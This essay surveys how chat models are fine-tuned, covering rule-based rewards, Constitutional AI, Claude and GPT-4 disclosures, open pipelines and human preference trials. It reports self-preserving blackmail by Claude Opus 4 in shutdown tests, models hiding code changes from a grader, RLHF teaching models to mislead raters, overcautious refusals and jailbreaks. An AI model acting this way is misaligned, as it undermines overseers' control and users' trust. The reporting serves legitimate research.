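OpenAI's main tool for correcting refusals was the rule-based reward model. Despite its name, this was not a network trained on comparisons. It was GPT-4 itself, given written rules and asked to classify an answer, with no worked examples in the prompt. It worked as follows:

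1. *Choose a prompt.* OpenAI used classifiers and human reviewers to sort prompts by content. Some requested harmful material, and others were safe to answer.
2. *Answer it.* The version of GPT-4 in training wrote a reply.
3. *Classify the reply.* The classifier received the reply, a rubric written by people and, optionally, the prompt. It then chose one of the rubric's options. OpenAI's short illustration has four: a refusal in the desired style, a refusal in an undesired style (such as an evasive one), disallowed content, and a safe answer that does not refuse.
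4. *Adjust the reward.* The chosen option supplied an extra reward during PPO, on top of the ordinary reward model's score. On harmful prompts, the model earned it by refusing. On safe prompts, it earned it by not refusing.

The same reply can earn a reward on one prompt but not on another, so the policy depends largely on how OpenAI sorted the prompts.

The four options are only an illustration, and the full refusal rubric in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* has 18. The plainest acceptable refusal consists of an apology and a statement of inability, without reasons or any mention of safety or policy. A reply counts as only a partial refusal if it judges the user's request, refers to the assistant as "we" or ends by inviting further questions. However, one of the refusals that OpenAI displayed as an improvement ends with such an invitation. A separate rubric for medical and legal advice requires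 a disclaimer of expertise, conditional wording and a suggestion to consult a professional, and it rules out specific doses.

The rule-based reward sometimes conflicted with the ordinary reward model, which had learned undesired preferences from human rankings. OpenAI rewrote some of the conflicting comparisons and calculated how heavily to weight the rule-based reward to overcome those preferences. It also added machine-written examples of the desired refusal style to the supervised data, to make exploration easier during PPO. These examples address the limit that Verma ran into with his malformed search queries.

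To keep GPT-4 from refusing anything that resembled a harmful request, OpenAI had its models rewrite harmful prompts into nearly identical harmless ones. Rule-based reward models then checked that GPT-4 did not refuse these. Labellers also tried to get around the intended behaviour, and more than 50 outside experts tested the model in fields such as cybersecurity and biological risk. Training on some of the resulting data made the model more robust but did not stop "jailbreaks", prompts that circumvent a model's restrictions.

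OpenAI concluded that fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour while its pre-trained capabilities, including the potential to produce harmful content, remain latent. Jailbreaks support this view. If a prompt can still elicit dangerous instructions, fine-tuning has made them less likely without removing the model's ability to write them.

### Why the GPT-3.5 comparison is weak evidence

OpenAI reported that GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5 and handled sensitive requests, such as those for medical advice, in line with OpenAI's policies 29% more often. It also reported that GPT-4 produced toxic text 0.73% of the time on RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of 100,000 sentence fragments from the web, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5.

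These figures compare two different models, although in the system card they follow a claim that the combined measures made GPT-4 safer than versions of the model without them. Both models had been through RLHF, so neither shows what an untuned model would do. They also had different base models, and OpenAI had filtered erotic text out of GPT-4's pre-training data, which could have reduced toxic output before fine-tuning. A more capable base model may also learn the same refusal policy more accurately.

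OpenAI would have to test GPT-4 with and without rule-based reward models on the same prompts to isolate their effect. The published before-and-after replies about bombs and cigarettes compare versions of GPT-4, but they are single examples that OpenAI selected. The percentage reductions are also hard to interpret without the underlying rates, since an 82% reduction could be a fall from 50% to 9% or from 5% to 0.9%.

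### Constitutional AI

OpenAI cited Anthropic's work as a precedent for its rule-based reward models. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had tested whether written principles could replace human judgements of harmfulness in *Constitutional AI*. One aim was to correct a fault in Anthropic's earlier assistant, which often gave canned refusals on sensitive subjects and could then remain evasive for the rest of the conversation. It did this because crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers to harmful prompts.

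The method starts with an assistant that Anthropic had trained by RLHF to be helpful, but had not trained to avoid harm. When asked how to break into a neighbour's wifi, it recommends an app. The researchers then ask it to identify ways in which its reply is harmful, unethical or illegal, and it writes a critique pointing out the invasion of privacy. When asked to rewrite the reply without the harmful content, it advises against the intrusion and mentions the legal risk.

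Each pair of critique and revision instructions forms one principle. Bai and colleagues wrote 16 principles, many of them similar, and drew one at random for each revision. They used 182,831 prompts designed to provoke harmful replies; people wrote 42,496 of these and a model wrote the rest. They revised the answer to each prompt four times in succession, which produced more than 730,000 revised answers. They then fine-tuned a fresh pre-trained model on these and on the helpful assistant's answers to 135,296 ordinary prompts. They used half the learning rate of pre-training, whereas Lambert reports a 30-fold reduction for OLMo 2.

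The second stage resembles RLHF, except that a model makes the comparisons about harm:

1. The model from the supervised stage writes two answers to a harmful prompt.
2. A separate feedback model reads the conversation, both answers and one of 16 principles for comparing answers. A typical principle asks which answer a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give.
3. The feedback model gives probabilities for "A" and "B" as the better answer. These become the training target, so a 70% preference for A counts as 0.7 and not as a certain win.
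4. The researchers train a reward model (which Anthropic calls a preference model) on 182,831 of these comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness. They then use it for reinforcement learning in the usual way.

In one variant, the feedback model reasoned step by step before choosing. It then usually gave its choice a probability close to 100%, and training on these labels led to extreme answers. The researchers got better results by limiting the probabilities to between 40% and 60%.

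The feedback model in the main version was a pre-trained language model with a few worked examples in its prompt and no training on human judgements of harm. Bai and colleagues tested such models on 438 pairs of answers, about half of which they had written to be difficult. Larger models identified the better answer more reliably, and step-by-step reasoning brought them close to reward models trained on several hundred thousand human comparisons. Pre-training had thus given these models much of the ability to tell a harmful answer from a harmless one, and fine-tuning used that ability to change how the chat model behaved.

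Critiques helped small models but made no noticeable difference to large ones, whose critiques were often inaccurate or overstated. The revised answers were still usually less harmful. Using more principles did not improve the harmlessness scores either, although the researchers expected it to make the answers more varied and so help reinforcement learning.

#### What the trial found

Crowdworkers talked to two models at a time and chose the better reply at each step. They made 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness, covering 24 versions of the models. The researchers converted these choices into Elo scores, which are also used in chess and rely on the same logistic formula as a reward model.

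The model from the supervised stage was more helpful and less harmful than the base model. After reinforcement learning, the constitutional models were less harmful than models Anthropic trained on human judgements of both helpfulness and harm, both overall and at a given level of helpfulness. They were almost never evasive and usually explained their objections.

Part of this advantage came from the trial's instructions. Anthropic told the crowdworkers to prefer a thoughtful answer to an evasive one when both were equally harmless. The workers whose earlier judgements trained the comparison model had not received that instruction and had often rewarded evasion, so the trial penalised the comparison model for behaviour that its training had encouraged. The two groups of workers also came from different companies.

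Separate harmfulness ratings by another model, on a scale from 0 to 4, support this reading. By these ratings, the comparison model became less harmful during training, even though its Elo score for harmlessness fell in the later stages. The trial is good evidence that AI feedback can replace human feedback on harm, but weaker evidence that AI feedback is better, because human judgements with the new instruction might have worked just as well.

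The constitutional models could also over-optimise their reward. With too much training, they responded too harshly to harmful prompts or added stock phrases to most replies, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". The behaviour appeared to improve when the researchers rewrote the principles to discourage accusatory answers, though they judged this by reading samples and did not measure it.

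In the experiment, the principles replaced human labels only for harmlessness. People still wrote many of the prompts, made every comparison of helpfulness and trained the assistant that wrote the first answers.

### Claude 2 and Claude 2.1

The largest model in Anthropic's *Constitutional AI*, published seven months before Claude 2 was released, had 52 billion parameters. Anthropic has not disclosed the size of Claude 2. Credo AI's *Anthropic Claude* (2023), a risk profile from the month of the release, quotes the Claude 2 model card on its training data, which included public web text, licensed datasets and material from users and crowdworkers. The data ran to early 2023, and roughly 10% of it was not in English. Anthropic had published some of the human feedback data with its earlier research, but not the exact composition of the final fine-tuning data.

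Credo AI says the card indicates that Claude 2 largely followed the designs in Anthropic's papers, but warns that the commercial model probably differed from the research models in important ways. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card* also names Constitutional AI among the methods used for Claude 3 and its predecessors. Anthropic's use of Constitutional AI on Claude 2 is therefore well established, but the number of comparisons, the settings and the size of the effect are not.

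The principles had also changed by the time of Claude 2. Bai and colleagues said they chose theirs ad hoc for research. Time reported that the later constitution drew on the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights and included principles meant to reflect non-Western perspectives. Under one principle, the model was to choose the response least intended to build a relationship with the user. Results from the 16 research principles cannot show how well these later ones worked.

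Anthropic's *Claude 2.1 Model Card Appendix* describes Claude 2.1, released in November 2023, as "not a new base model" and as similar to Claude 2 in most respects. Its improvements in honesty must therefore have come mainly from changes after pre-training, but Anthropic did not describe those changes.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 2.1* (2023) reports that Claude 2.1 made half as many false statements as Claude 2. Anthropic tested the models with 150 open-ended questions, many of them so difficult that it did not expect a language model to answer correctly. Wrong answers counted as errors, but admissions of uncertainty did not. A model asked for Bolivia's fifth most populous city, for example, would be marked wrong for naming a different city but not for saying "I'm not sure." Claude 2.1 was much more likely than Claude 2 to decline to answer when it might otherwise have been wrong.

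That result does not require new knowledge, since a model that gives 60 wrong answers can halve its false statements by learning to decline 30 of those questions. The model does need some signal of which answers are unreliable, because declining at random would also remove correct answers. The improvement is best described as a change in behavior, perhaps with better use of information the model already had about its own uncertainty. Anthropic also chose questions that probed known weaknesses, so the improvement in ordinary use may have been smaller.

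In a separate test on long documents, Claude 2.1 gave 30% fewer incorrect answers and was three to four times less likely to wrongly conclude that a document supported a claim. Anthropic said these evaluations were at an early stage. The facts were in the prompt, so the improvement reflects better reading of the supplied text rather than better recall.

Anthropic trained Claude 2 for a context window of 200,000 tokens but limited the product to 100,000. Claude 2.1 made the full window available and was better at finding information in the middle of a long text.

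### OpenAI's later methods

Since GPT-4, OpenAI has published more about how it wants its models to behave and how it trains them to do so. In May 2024 it released the first version of its Model Spec, which sets out the intended behavior and whose instructions take priority when they conflict. OpenAI intended the document to guide the people who produce its RLHF data, and planned to explore whether models could learn from it directly.

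*Deliberative Alignment* (Guan et al., 2024) describes how OpenAI trained its o-series reasoning models to apply safety policies. A model first receives a request with the relevant policy and writes out its reasoning and an answer. A second model, which also has the policy, filters out poor examples. OpenAI then removes the policy from the prompts and fine-tunes a model on the remaining reasoning and answers, so the tuned model has to recall the policy from its weights. In the reinforcement learning that follows, a judge with access to the policy scores the final answers but does not see the reasoning.

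Deliberative alignment teaches the model the policy itself, whereas GPT-4's rule-based reward models rewarded answers that satisfied a rubric without requiring GPT-4 to learn the rubric's contents. Unless the policy text was already in the pre-training data, fine-tuning here adds knowledge, though that knowledge is about the model's own rules.

A model trained to refuse treats each request as either acceptable or unacceptable, which works badly when the same information could help a student or an attacker. With GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI introduced another method, which Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI describe in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025). It scores the answer for both safety and helpfulness, so the model can earn a reward by giving general information and leaving out dangerous details. An early version of GPT-4 had the same problem with refusals in the cigarette example,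 where it reacted to the subject of the request instead of the danger of answering it.

These documents describe methods in far more detail than the *GPT-4 Technical Report* did, but they don't give outsiders the data for a current model. OpenAI has also explained particular failures, such as the overly flattering GPT-4o update it withdrew in April 2025.

### Anthropic's later methods

Anthropic continued to use human judges. Its account of how it uses personal data describes a model that writes several answers to a prompt and human reviewers who assess them for quality, helpfulness, safety and accuracy. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* gives the most detailed account of what the company has since added. That work began with a failure in Claude 4, Anthropic's 2025 generation of models.

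Anthropic placed the models in fictional situations where they acted as agents with tools and were threatened with shutdown. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer in up to 96% of trials. Anthropic considered whether its training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, or whether the behaviour came from pre-training and later training had failed to suppress it. It now believes the second explanation is largely correct. At the time, the vast majority of its alignment training was RLHF on chats without tools. When it ran a smaller version of that training on a smaller model, the rate of misconduct fell only slightly and then levelled off.

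The finding limits any claim that RLHF gives a model a general character, because training on conversations had produced acceptable behaviour in conversation, but much of that behaviour did not carry over to settings where the model could take actions. The finding also suggests that a chat model gets undesirable behaviour as well as knowledge from its base model, and that fine-tuning has to cover the situations in which that behaviour appears.

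Anthropic then tried several kinds of training data on Claude Sonnet 4 and measured the average rate of misconduct in three tests: blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime.

| Training data | Rate of misconduct |
|---|---|
| Before the additional training | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, with answers in which the model behaved well | 15% |
| The same scenarios, with answers rewritten to include ethical reasoning | 3% |
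| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | About 3% |

The advice dataset contained only three million tokens, about one twenty-eighth the size of the larger set of similar scenarios. Its examples look quite unlike the tests because the user faces the dilemma and the model gives advice. The model trained on it also did better in a broader assessment of alignment. Anthropic infers that explaining why an action is right can teach more than demonstrating the action. The result fits that view, although the datasets also differed in other ways, including subject and quality.

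In another experiment, Anthropic trained a model on documents about its constitution and on fictional stories about AIs that behave admirably. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although these documents were unrelated to the blackmail scenario. The advantage persisted through later reinforcement learning. Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on its test of agentic misconduct, but says its methods cannot yet rule out catastrophic autonomous action in other circumstances.

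#### A constitution in the weights

The constitution that guided the 2022 experiment was a list of principles. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) is instead a long description of the values and character the company wants Claude to have. Anthropic released the full text for anyone to use without permission.

Some of Claude's constitution became public before Anthropic published it. Willison (2026) recounts in *Claude's new constitution* that Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long document about its values shortly after the model's release in late 2025. This text was not in the system prompt, the standing instructions that Anthropic gives the model at the start of a conversation. Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that the company had used the document in training. The published version is more than 35,000 tokens long, over ten times the length of the model's published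 system prompt.

This is a clear case of training adding new knowledge. Anthropic's unpublished text could not have reached the model through an ordinary web crawl, and the model could reproduce at least much of it. Answering preference questions might not have had the same effect, because Anthropic's document training resembles pre-training in that the model learns from running text. Pre-training and post-training are less distinct here than the usual description of post-training suggests.

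#### The newest disclosures

Anthropic publishes long system cards and short summaries for its newest models. The summaries on its Transparency Hub (Anthropic, 2026) describe training in nearly the same way for Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, both released in September 2026, and for Haiku 5.5, released in October. Each model was pre-trained on large, diverse datasets and then underwent "substantial post-training" intended to make it an effective assistant with the values in Anthropic's constitution. The summaries mention synthetic data and user data but do not name RLHF, Constitutional AI or any other algorithm.

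According to the safety results on the same page, Anthropic saw Claude hide code changes from an automated grader in order to pass during some training exercises. This suggests that the models train on programming tasks with automated checks, and that these checks can reward cheating. When Anthropic later gave Sonnet 5.5 records of such sessions and asked it to summarise its work, the model mentioned the hidden changes 96.2% of the time.

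A product's test results can also reflect parts of the system other than the tuned weights. When Anthropic tested Sonnet 5.5 on politically sensitive requests, the model acknowledged other viewpoints in 41.4% of cases without added instructions. With the same weights, it did so in 60.2% of cases on claude.ai, where a system prompt asks for even-handedness.

The system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two versions of one model released in June 2026, gives a similar example. Testing found some regressions in conversations about suicide and self-harm. Anthropic largely dealt with them by changing the claude.ai system prompt, and planned to address them through training in later models. Fable 5 also has safety classifiers that Mythos 5 lacks, although the underlying weights are identical. Someone who didn't know this might mistake the classifiers' effects for those of fine-tuning when comparing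 the two products.

### Pipelines with published data

Some developers have documented their models more fully, and the table covers three of these models, with approximate data sizes. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes Meta's models. Lambert and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI documented a recipe for tuning Llama's base models in *Tulu 3* (2024), and the same institute published an entire pipeline, including pre-training data, in *Olmo 3* (2025).

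| Model | Pre-training | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference stage | Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | Published scores after each stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 15 trillion tokens | Six rounds; over 25 million synthetic examples in the fine-tuning data | DPO in each of the six rounds | Not a separate stage | No complete breakdown |
| Tülu 3, 8 billion parameters | Uses the Llama 3.1 base model | 939,000 examples | 270,000 pairs, DPO | 30,000 prompts | Average of its tests: 60.4, 64.4, 64.8 |
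| Olmo 3 Think, 32 billion parameters | 6 trillion tokens | 2.3 million examples | 200,000 pairs, DPO | 100,000 prompts | AIME 2025, a mathematics contest: 66%, 71%, 73% |

In each round of Llama's post-training, Meta collected new human comparisons, trained a reward model, used it to select the best of 10 to 30 sampled answers for supervised fine-tuning, and then applied DPO. The best model from one round helped produce the data for the next, so the "supervised data" already contained the results of earlier preference training. The stages are therefore less distinct in practice than in a diagram.

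The Tülu results varied by test. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 76.2% after supervised fine-tuning to 84.3% after DPO and 87.6% after reinforcement learning. Scores on a test of precise instruction-following rose from 72.8% to 82.4%. Accuracy on PopQA, which asks for facts about well-known and obscure subjects, barely changed, from 29.3% to 29.1%. The later stages improved the use of knowledge and the handling of problems, but there was no sign that they added general knowledge. The average score on safety tests fell from 93.1% to 85.5%.

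These numbers start after supervised fine-tuning, so they do not measure how much that first stage added to the base model. The model also had only one attempt at each problem, so the mathematical gains could reflect new ability or greater reliability. Other researchers can investigate both questions because the institute released the data, code and intermediate models.

Anthropic's 2022 Constitutional AI experiment used about 318,000 comparisons in all, slightly more than Tülu 3 used for DPO two years later. A few hundred thousand preference pairs were evidently enough to change a model's behavior considerably, so a similar number is plausible for GPT-4 or Claude 2. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has confirmed a figure, however, and commercial developers could afford many more.

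### What remains secret

Disclosure about post-training has not improved steadily. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, scores developers on 100 indicators. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in the December 2025 edition.

Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, the company's entry in that edition, gives Anthropic points on only three of the first 18 indicators, all of which concern data. Anthropic earned them for naming its general methods of acquiring data, describing its web crawler and telling users how it uses their data. It did not earn points for disclosing its main sources of human-written or synthetic data, the purpose of the synthetic data, or the amount of data. Anthropic described most of this information as proprietary.

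Stanford CRFM gave Anthropic no credit for disclosing its labelling instructions because, although the company had published detailed instructions in its earlier research on RLHF, it was unclear whether it still used them. The same doubt applies to any attempt to reconstruct a commercial model from a research paper. Anthropic also received no point for disclosing pay and working conditions, because it provided standards for workers' wellbeing but no information on compensation.

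OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed the main methods they used to train GPT-4 and Claude 2, and many of the changes in behavior they intended. Much of the way the models refuse requests probably came from fine-tuning, because both companies trained for it with explicit rules. Neither company has disclosed how many demonstrations or comparisons its model received, or what share of the total computing power fine-tuning used. That share was less than 2% for InstructGPT, but it may have been different for GPT-4.

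The most useful missing evidence is scores for the same model after each training stage, like those published for Tülu 3. OpenAI published a few comparisons between GPT-4's base and final versions, but did not separate the effects of supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and the rule-based rewards. Anthropic published no scores for a base version of Claude 2.

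## Trials in which people compare answers

Researchers can test whether fine-tuning improves a chat model by showing people answers from before and after it and asking which they prefer. OpenAI and Anthropic both published large trials like this in 2022, using predecessors of GPT-4 and Claude 2. The trials measure approval, which reflects a mix of the model's knowledge, how easily people can access that knowledge, and the model's conduct.

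### Win rates and Elo scores

In a typical trial, a rater reads a prompt and one answer from each of two models. The trial is blind if the rater does not know which model wrote which answer. The software shuffles the order of the answers so that a habit of choosing the first one does not favour either model. A model's win rate is the share of comparisons in which raters choose its answer, and 50% means the two models are level.

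Researchers who compare many models often convert win rates into Elo scores. If one model's score is d points higher than another's, the probability that a rater prefers its answer is:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

For a gap of 100 points, 10^(−0.25) is 0.56, so the stronger model should win 1/1.56, or 64%, of comparisons. A gap of 200 points means 76%, and a gap of 400 means 91%. This is the Bradley-Terry model again in different units, with one point of reward-model score equal to about 174 Elo points. Only the gaps have meaning, so a high Elo score shows that raters prefer a model to the others in the trial, not that the model is good.

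Elo scores let researchers rank two models that nobody has compared directly, but this works only if preferences are transitive. Raters might prefer A to B for its accuracy and B to C for its friendliness, but prefer C to A.

### InstructGPT against GPT-3

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports the founding trial for models that follow general instructions. OpenAI fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. It hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI to write the demonstrations, rank answers for the reward model and judge the finished models. It screened them partly for whether they ranked answers as its own researchers did. Of the 19 who answered a survey, about three-quarters were under 35, and the largest national groups were Filipino and Bangladeshi (22% each) and American (17%).

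| Dataset | Training prompts | Source of the prompts | What the labellers added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 12,725 | 11,295 from labellers, 1,430 from customers | An answer to each prompt |
| Rankings | 33,207 | 6,623 from labellers, 26,584 from customers | A ranking of four to nine answers |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | All from customers | Nothing, since the reward model scored the answers |

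A ranking of four answers gives six pairs and a ranking of nine gives 36, so the reward model learned from far more comparisons than prompts. Nearly half of the prompts in the ranking data asked the model to write something, such as a story or an advertisement, and only about one in eight was an open factual question, so the labellers judged writing more often than knowledge. Over 96% of the data was in English.

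The test prompts came from customers whose prompts OpenAI had not used in training. The table below gives the results for the largest InstructGPT against other versions of the same base model, with each win rate converted into an Elo gap by the formula above.

| Opponent | InstructGPT's win rate | Elo gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85% | About 300 |
| GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt | 71% | About 155 |
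| GPT-3 fine-tuned on the FLAN tasks | 78% | About 220 |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on the T0 tasks | 79% | About 230 |

GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt is the fairest comparison for InstructGPT, because the prompt shows the base model that it should answer. Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for good prompts, and the team used the one whose answers scored highest with the reward model. This prompt cut InstructGPT's lead over GPT-3 from about 300 Elo points to about 155. If preferences add up as the Elo formula assumes, a short search for a prompt achieved roughly half of the apparent gain from fine-tuning, and a longer search might have achieved more.

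Labellers also preferred the outputs of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even when GPT-3 had the few-shot prompt. Because GPT-3 is over 100 times larger, InstructGPT's advantage probably came from applying its knowledge in a way that suited the request, rather than from having more knowledge.

The labellers may have favoured InstructGPT because it was trained on their own preferences. OpenAI therefore hired a second group, who had produced no training data and had not taken the screening test, and they preferred InstructGPT about as often. The researchers also worried that the test prompts put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, because customers had written them for early versions of InstructGPT. Prompts that customers had written for GPT-3 gave similar results. The preference therefore looks robust among paid raters and OpenAI's customers, though neither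 group represents the public. Even the original labellers agreed with each other on only about 73% of comparisons.

Fine-tuning took little computing power compared with pre-training. OpenAI used 3,640 petaflop/s-days to pre-train the largest GPT-3, 4.9 for supervised fine-tuning (0.13% as much) and 60 for reinforcement learning (1.6%). A petaflop/s-day is the work a machine does in a day at a quadrillion operations per second.

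The tuned models lost some ability. After reinforcement learning, they scored below GPT-3 on two tests of reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP), on HellaSwag, which tests the ability to predict how everyday situations continue, and on translation from French to English. Researchers call such a loss an "alignment tax". Ouyang and colleagues reduced it by mixing next-token training on GPT-3's pre-training data into the reinforcement learning. The resulting model scored above GPT-3 on HellaSwag but still below it in reading comprehension and translation. They also tried strengthening the KL penalty instead, but this lowered the reward considerably and never fully restored the reading scores.

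The labellers liked the versions with and without the extra pre-training data about equally, although their benchmark scores clearly differed. A preference trial can evidently miss a change in ability that an ordinary test detects, at least when few of the trial's prompts require that ability.

### Helpfulness and harmlessness at Anthropic

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes Anthropic's counterpart to InstructGPT, with models of 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Crowdworkers chatted with a model and chose between two replies at every turn. To test helpfulness, they asked for assistance and chose the more helpful and honest reply. To test harmlessness, they tried to provoke the model and chose the more harmful reply. They made about 118,000 comparisons of helpfulness and 44,000 of harmfulness.

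Helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted. A reward model trained only on helpfulness did much worse than chance at identifying the less harmful reply, and one trained only on harmlessness did much worse than chance at identifying the more helpful one. For example, the most obliging reply to a request for help with a bank robbery is also the most harmful. Larger reward models were less affected by this conflict when trained on both. When the researchers raised the weight on harmlessness from one to ten, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in the smallest model but by only 1.5% in the largest.

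Reinforcement learning could also make a model too cautious. Some early versions recommended therapy to any user who expressed even slight displeasure. The researchers blamed the way they had collected data. Crowdworkers had always picked the more harmful reply, so the model learned from the comparisons what to avoid but not how to reply thoughtfully to a harmful request, and a blanket refusal scored well. Training on a larger share of ordinary requests partly solved the problem, which Constitutional AI later addressed in another way. An assistant's ranking therefore depends on what raters ask it to do, and a model preferred for its helpfulness may still rank poorly on harmlessness.

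Anthropic's benchmark results were more favourable than OpenAI's, at least for large models. The researchers averaged accuracy over seven tests of knowledge, language and common sense. Small models scored lower after RLHF, but those with 13 and 52 billion parameters scored higher when the prompt contained no examples and about the same when it did. The researchers warned that studying only small models could lead to the wrong conclusion about how alignment training affects performance.

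If a gain disappears when the base model sees a few examples, fine-tuning seems to have made an existing ability easier to use. An experiment with programming leads to a similar conclusion. Bai and colleagues took models already fine-tuned on Python code and gave them RLHF on ordinary conversations, which contained almost no code. The largest model then solved more problems at every number of attempts tested, from one to 100. But the code model without RLHF did slightly better still when its prompt included a couple of worked examples, so the improvement doesn't show that RLHF added a new ability.

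### GPT-4 against GPT-3.5

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* describes one preference trial of GPT-4. OpenAI sampled one answer from GPT-4 and one from GPT-3.5 for each of 5,214 prompts that users had sent to ChatGPT or the API. Labellers saw the two answers in random order, without knowing which model had written which, and judged which one the user would have wanted. They preferred GPT-4's answer on 70.2% of the prompts, equivalent to a gap of about 150 Elo points. The margin of sampling error is a little over one percentage point.

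The result has the same weakness as OpenAI's safety comparison, because GPT-3.5 was also a tuned model with a different, weaker base. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, base GPT-4 scored 86.4% with a few-shot prompt, against 70.0% for GPT-3.5. On HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, the scores were 67.0% and 48.1%. Labellers may have preferred GPT-4 because it was right more often, because OpenAI had improved its fine-tuning, or both. OpenAI could have separated these explanations by giving both base models the same fine-tuning, or by including base GPT-4 in the trial. The InstructGPT trial avoids the problem because InstructGPT and the main models it was compared with all started from GPT-3.

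OpenAI also removed prompts with sensitive or disallowed content before the trial, so the 70.2% figure excludes the requests for which OpenAI designed its rule-based rewards.

### The pull of length, format and confidence

A rater with only a minute cannot check every claim in a long answer, and may go by features that are quicker to judge. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites studies in which people approved flawed answers that were long, assertive or sycophantic. It also describes an experiment by Singhal and colleagues (2023), who trained a model against a reward model fitted to upvotes on Stack Exchange. The trained model learned to write long answers of lower quality. Headings and bullet points can also appeal to raters because they make an answer look organised, whether or not its content is sound.

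Raters' instructions can also introduce bias. OpenAI asked its labellers to reward humility about uncertain matters, and its researchers suspect that this taught InstructGPT to hedge too much. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT wrote that there was no way to predict the result accurately. It listed considerations such as the density of the cannonball before saying that the pumpkin might break.

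Anthropic told its crowdworkers that lying is not helpful, but it did not expect them to check many facts, and they often preferred answers containing web links that did not work. On a sample of about 320 comparisons, the company's researchers and its crowdworkers agreed only 63% of the time, when chance would give 50%. The reward model had similar weaknesses, and scored a fluent but inaccurate account of American presidential elections much higher than an honest admission of ignorance. The researchers had written both answers themselves, so these may have differed from the answers the reward model was trained on, but reinforcement learning tends to push a model towards answers that the reward model overrates.

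### When approval rises and correctness does not

If raters can mistake a convincing answer for a correct one, a model trained on their approval could learn to convince them. Wen and colleagues tested this on tasks with known answers, using two models with seven billion parameters each. One read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs. Both models had already been through supervised fine-tuning, and the researchers compared them before and after reinforcement learning.

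The researchers tried two reward models for the reading task. They trained the general one on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare answers from two models, and the specific one on people's judgements of similar arguments. For programming, the reward depended on whether a program passed the two simplest tests for each problem. They chose this reward because people in a pilot study usually checked programs with a few simple tests.

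The raters were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes for each question, and 10 students with Python experience, who had ten minutes for each program. They could consult the passage or run the code, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
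| Reading, specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. Raters used the full three minutes on the reading questions and spent slightly longer on the programs than before, so they had not become careless. The tuned reading model produced more consistent arguments for wrong answers and more believable made-up evidence, including statistics. The tuned programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the few tests raters devised. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often, which suggests that the reward was the cause.

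#### A dispute over the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reading model had little chance of learning to answer correctly. The software cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were not given the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding plausible but could not check it. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

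They then reran the version with the general reward model, this time giving both the reading model and the reward model the full passage. They also switched to a newer language model that could handle the length, and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had not improved in the original experiment. When they kept the newer model but again cut the passage short for the reading model and withheld it from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance, so the gain depended on access to the passage.

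According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers replied that the limits were deliberate, because real judges often lack the time or information to check an answer. That describes much human feedback fairly, but their paper made a different claim, that the set-up was standard practice. The critique also has gaps, since it did not repeat the trial with human raters and retrained only one of the three settings. In the programming task, the software cut off about a third of the prompts and limited answers to 384 tokens, which might have encouraged dense code, but nobody has tested how much this contributed.

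The experiment remains good evidence that approval and correctness can diverge when the source of the reward cannot check the answer, but it is a poor guide to how often this happens in a well-run training programme. Its figures should not be applied to GPT-4 or Claude 2. Chandna and colleagues themselves accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and note that this has happened in commercial systems trained on users' feedback.

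### Attempts to improve the judging

Statistical adjustment can remove some of the bias towards length and format. A style-controlled ranking adds a term to the Elo calculation for differences in length and layout, and estimates its size from all the votes. Chatbot Arena introduced such a ranking in 2024. Suppose model A beats model B 60% of the time, a gap of 70 Elo points, and A's answers are usually longer. If that difference in length is worth 70 points by itself, as estimated from votes across all the models, the adjusted gap is zero. The correction is imprecise, because sometimes the extra content makes a longer answer better, and it does not address errors in short, plain answers.

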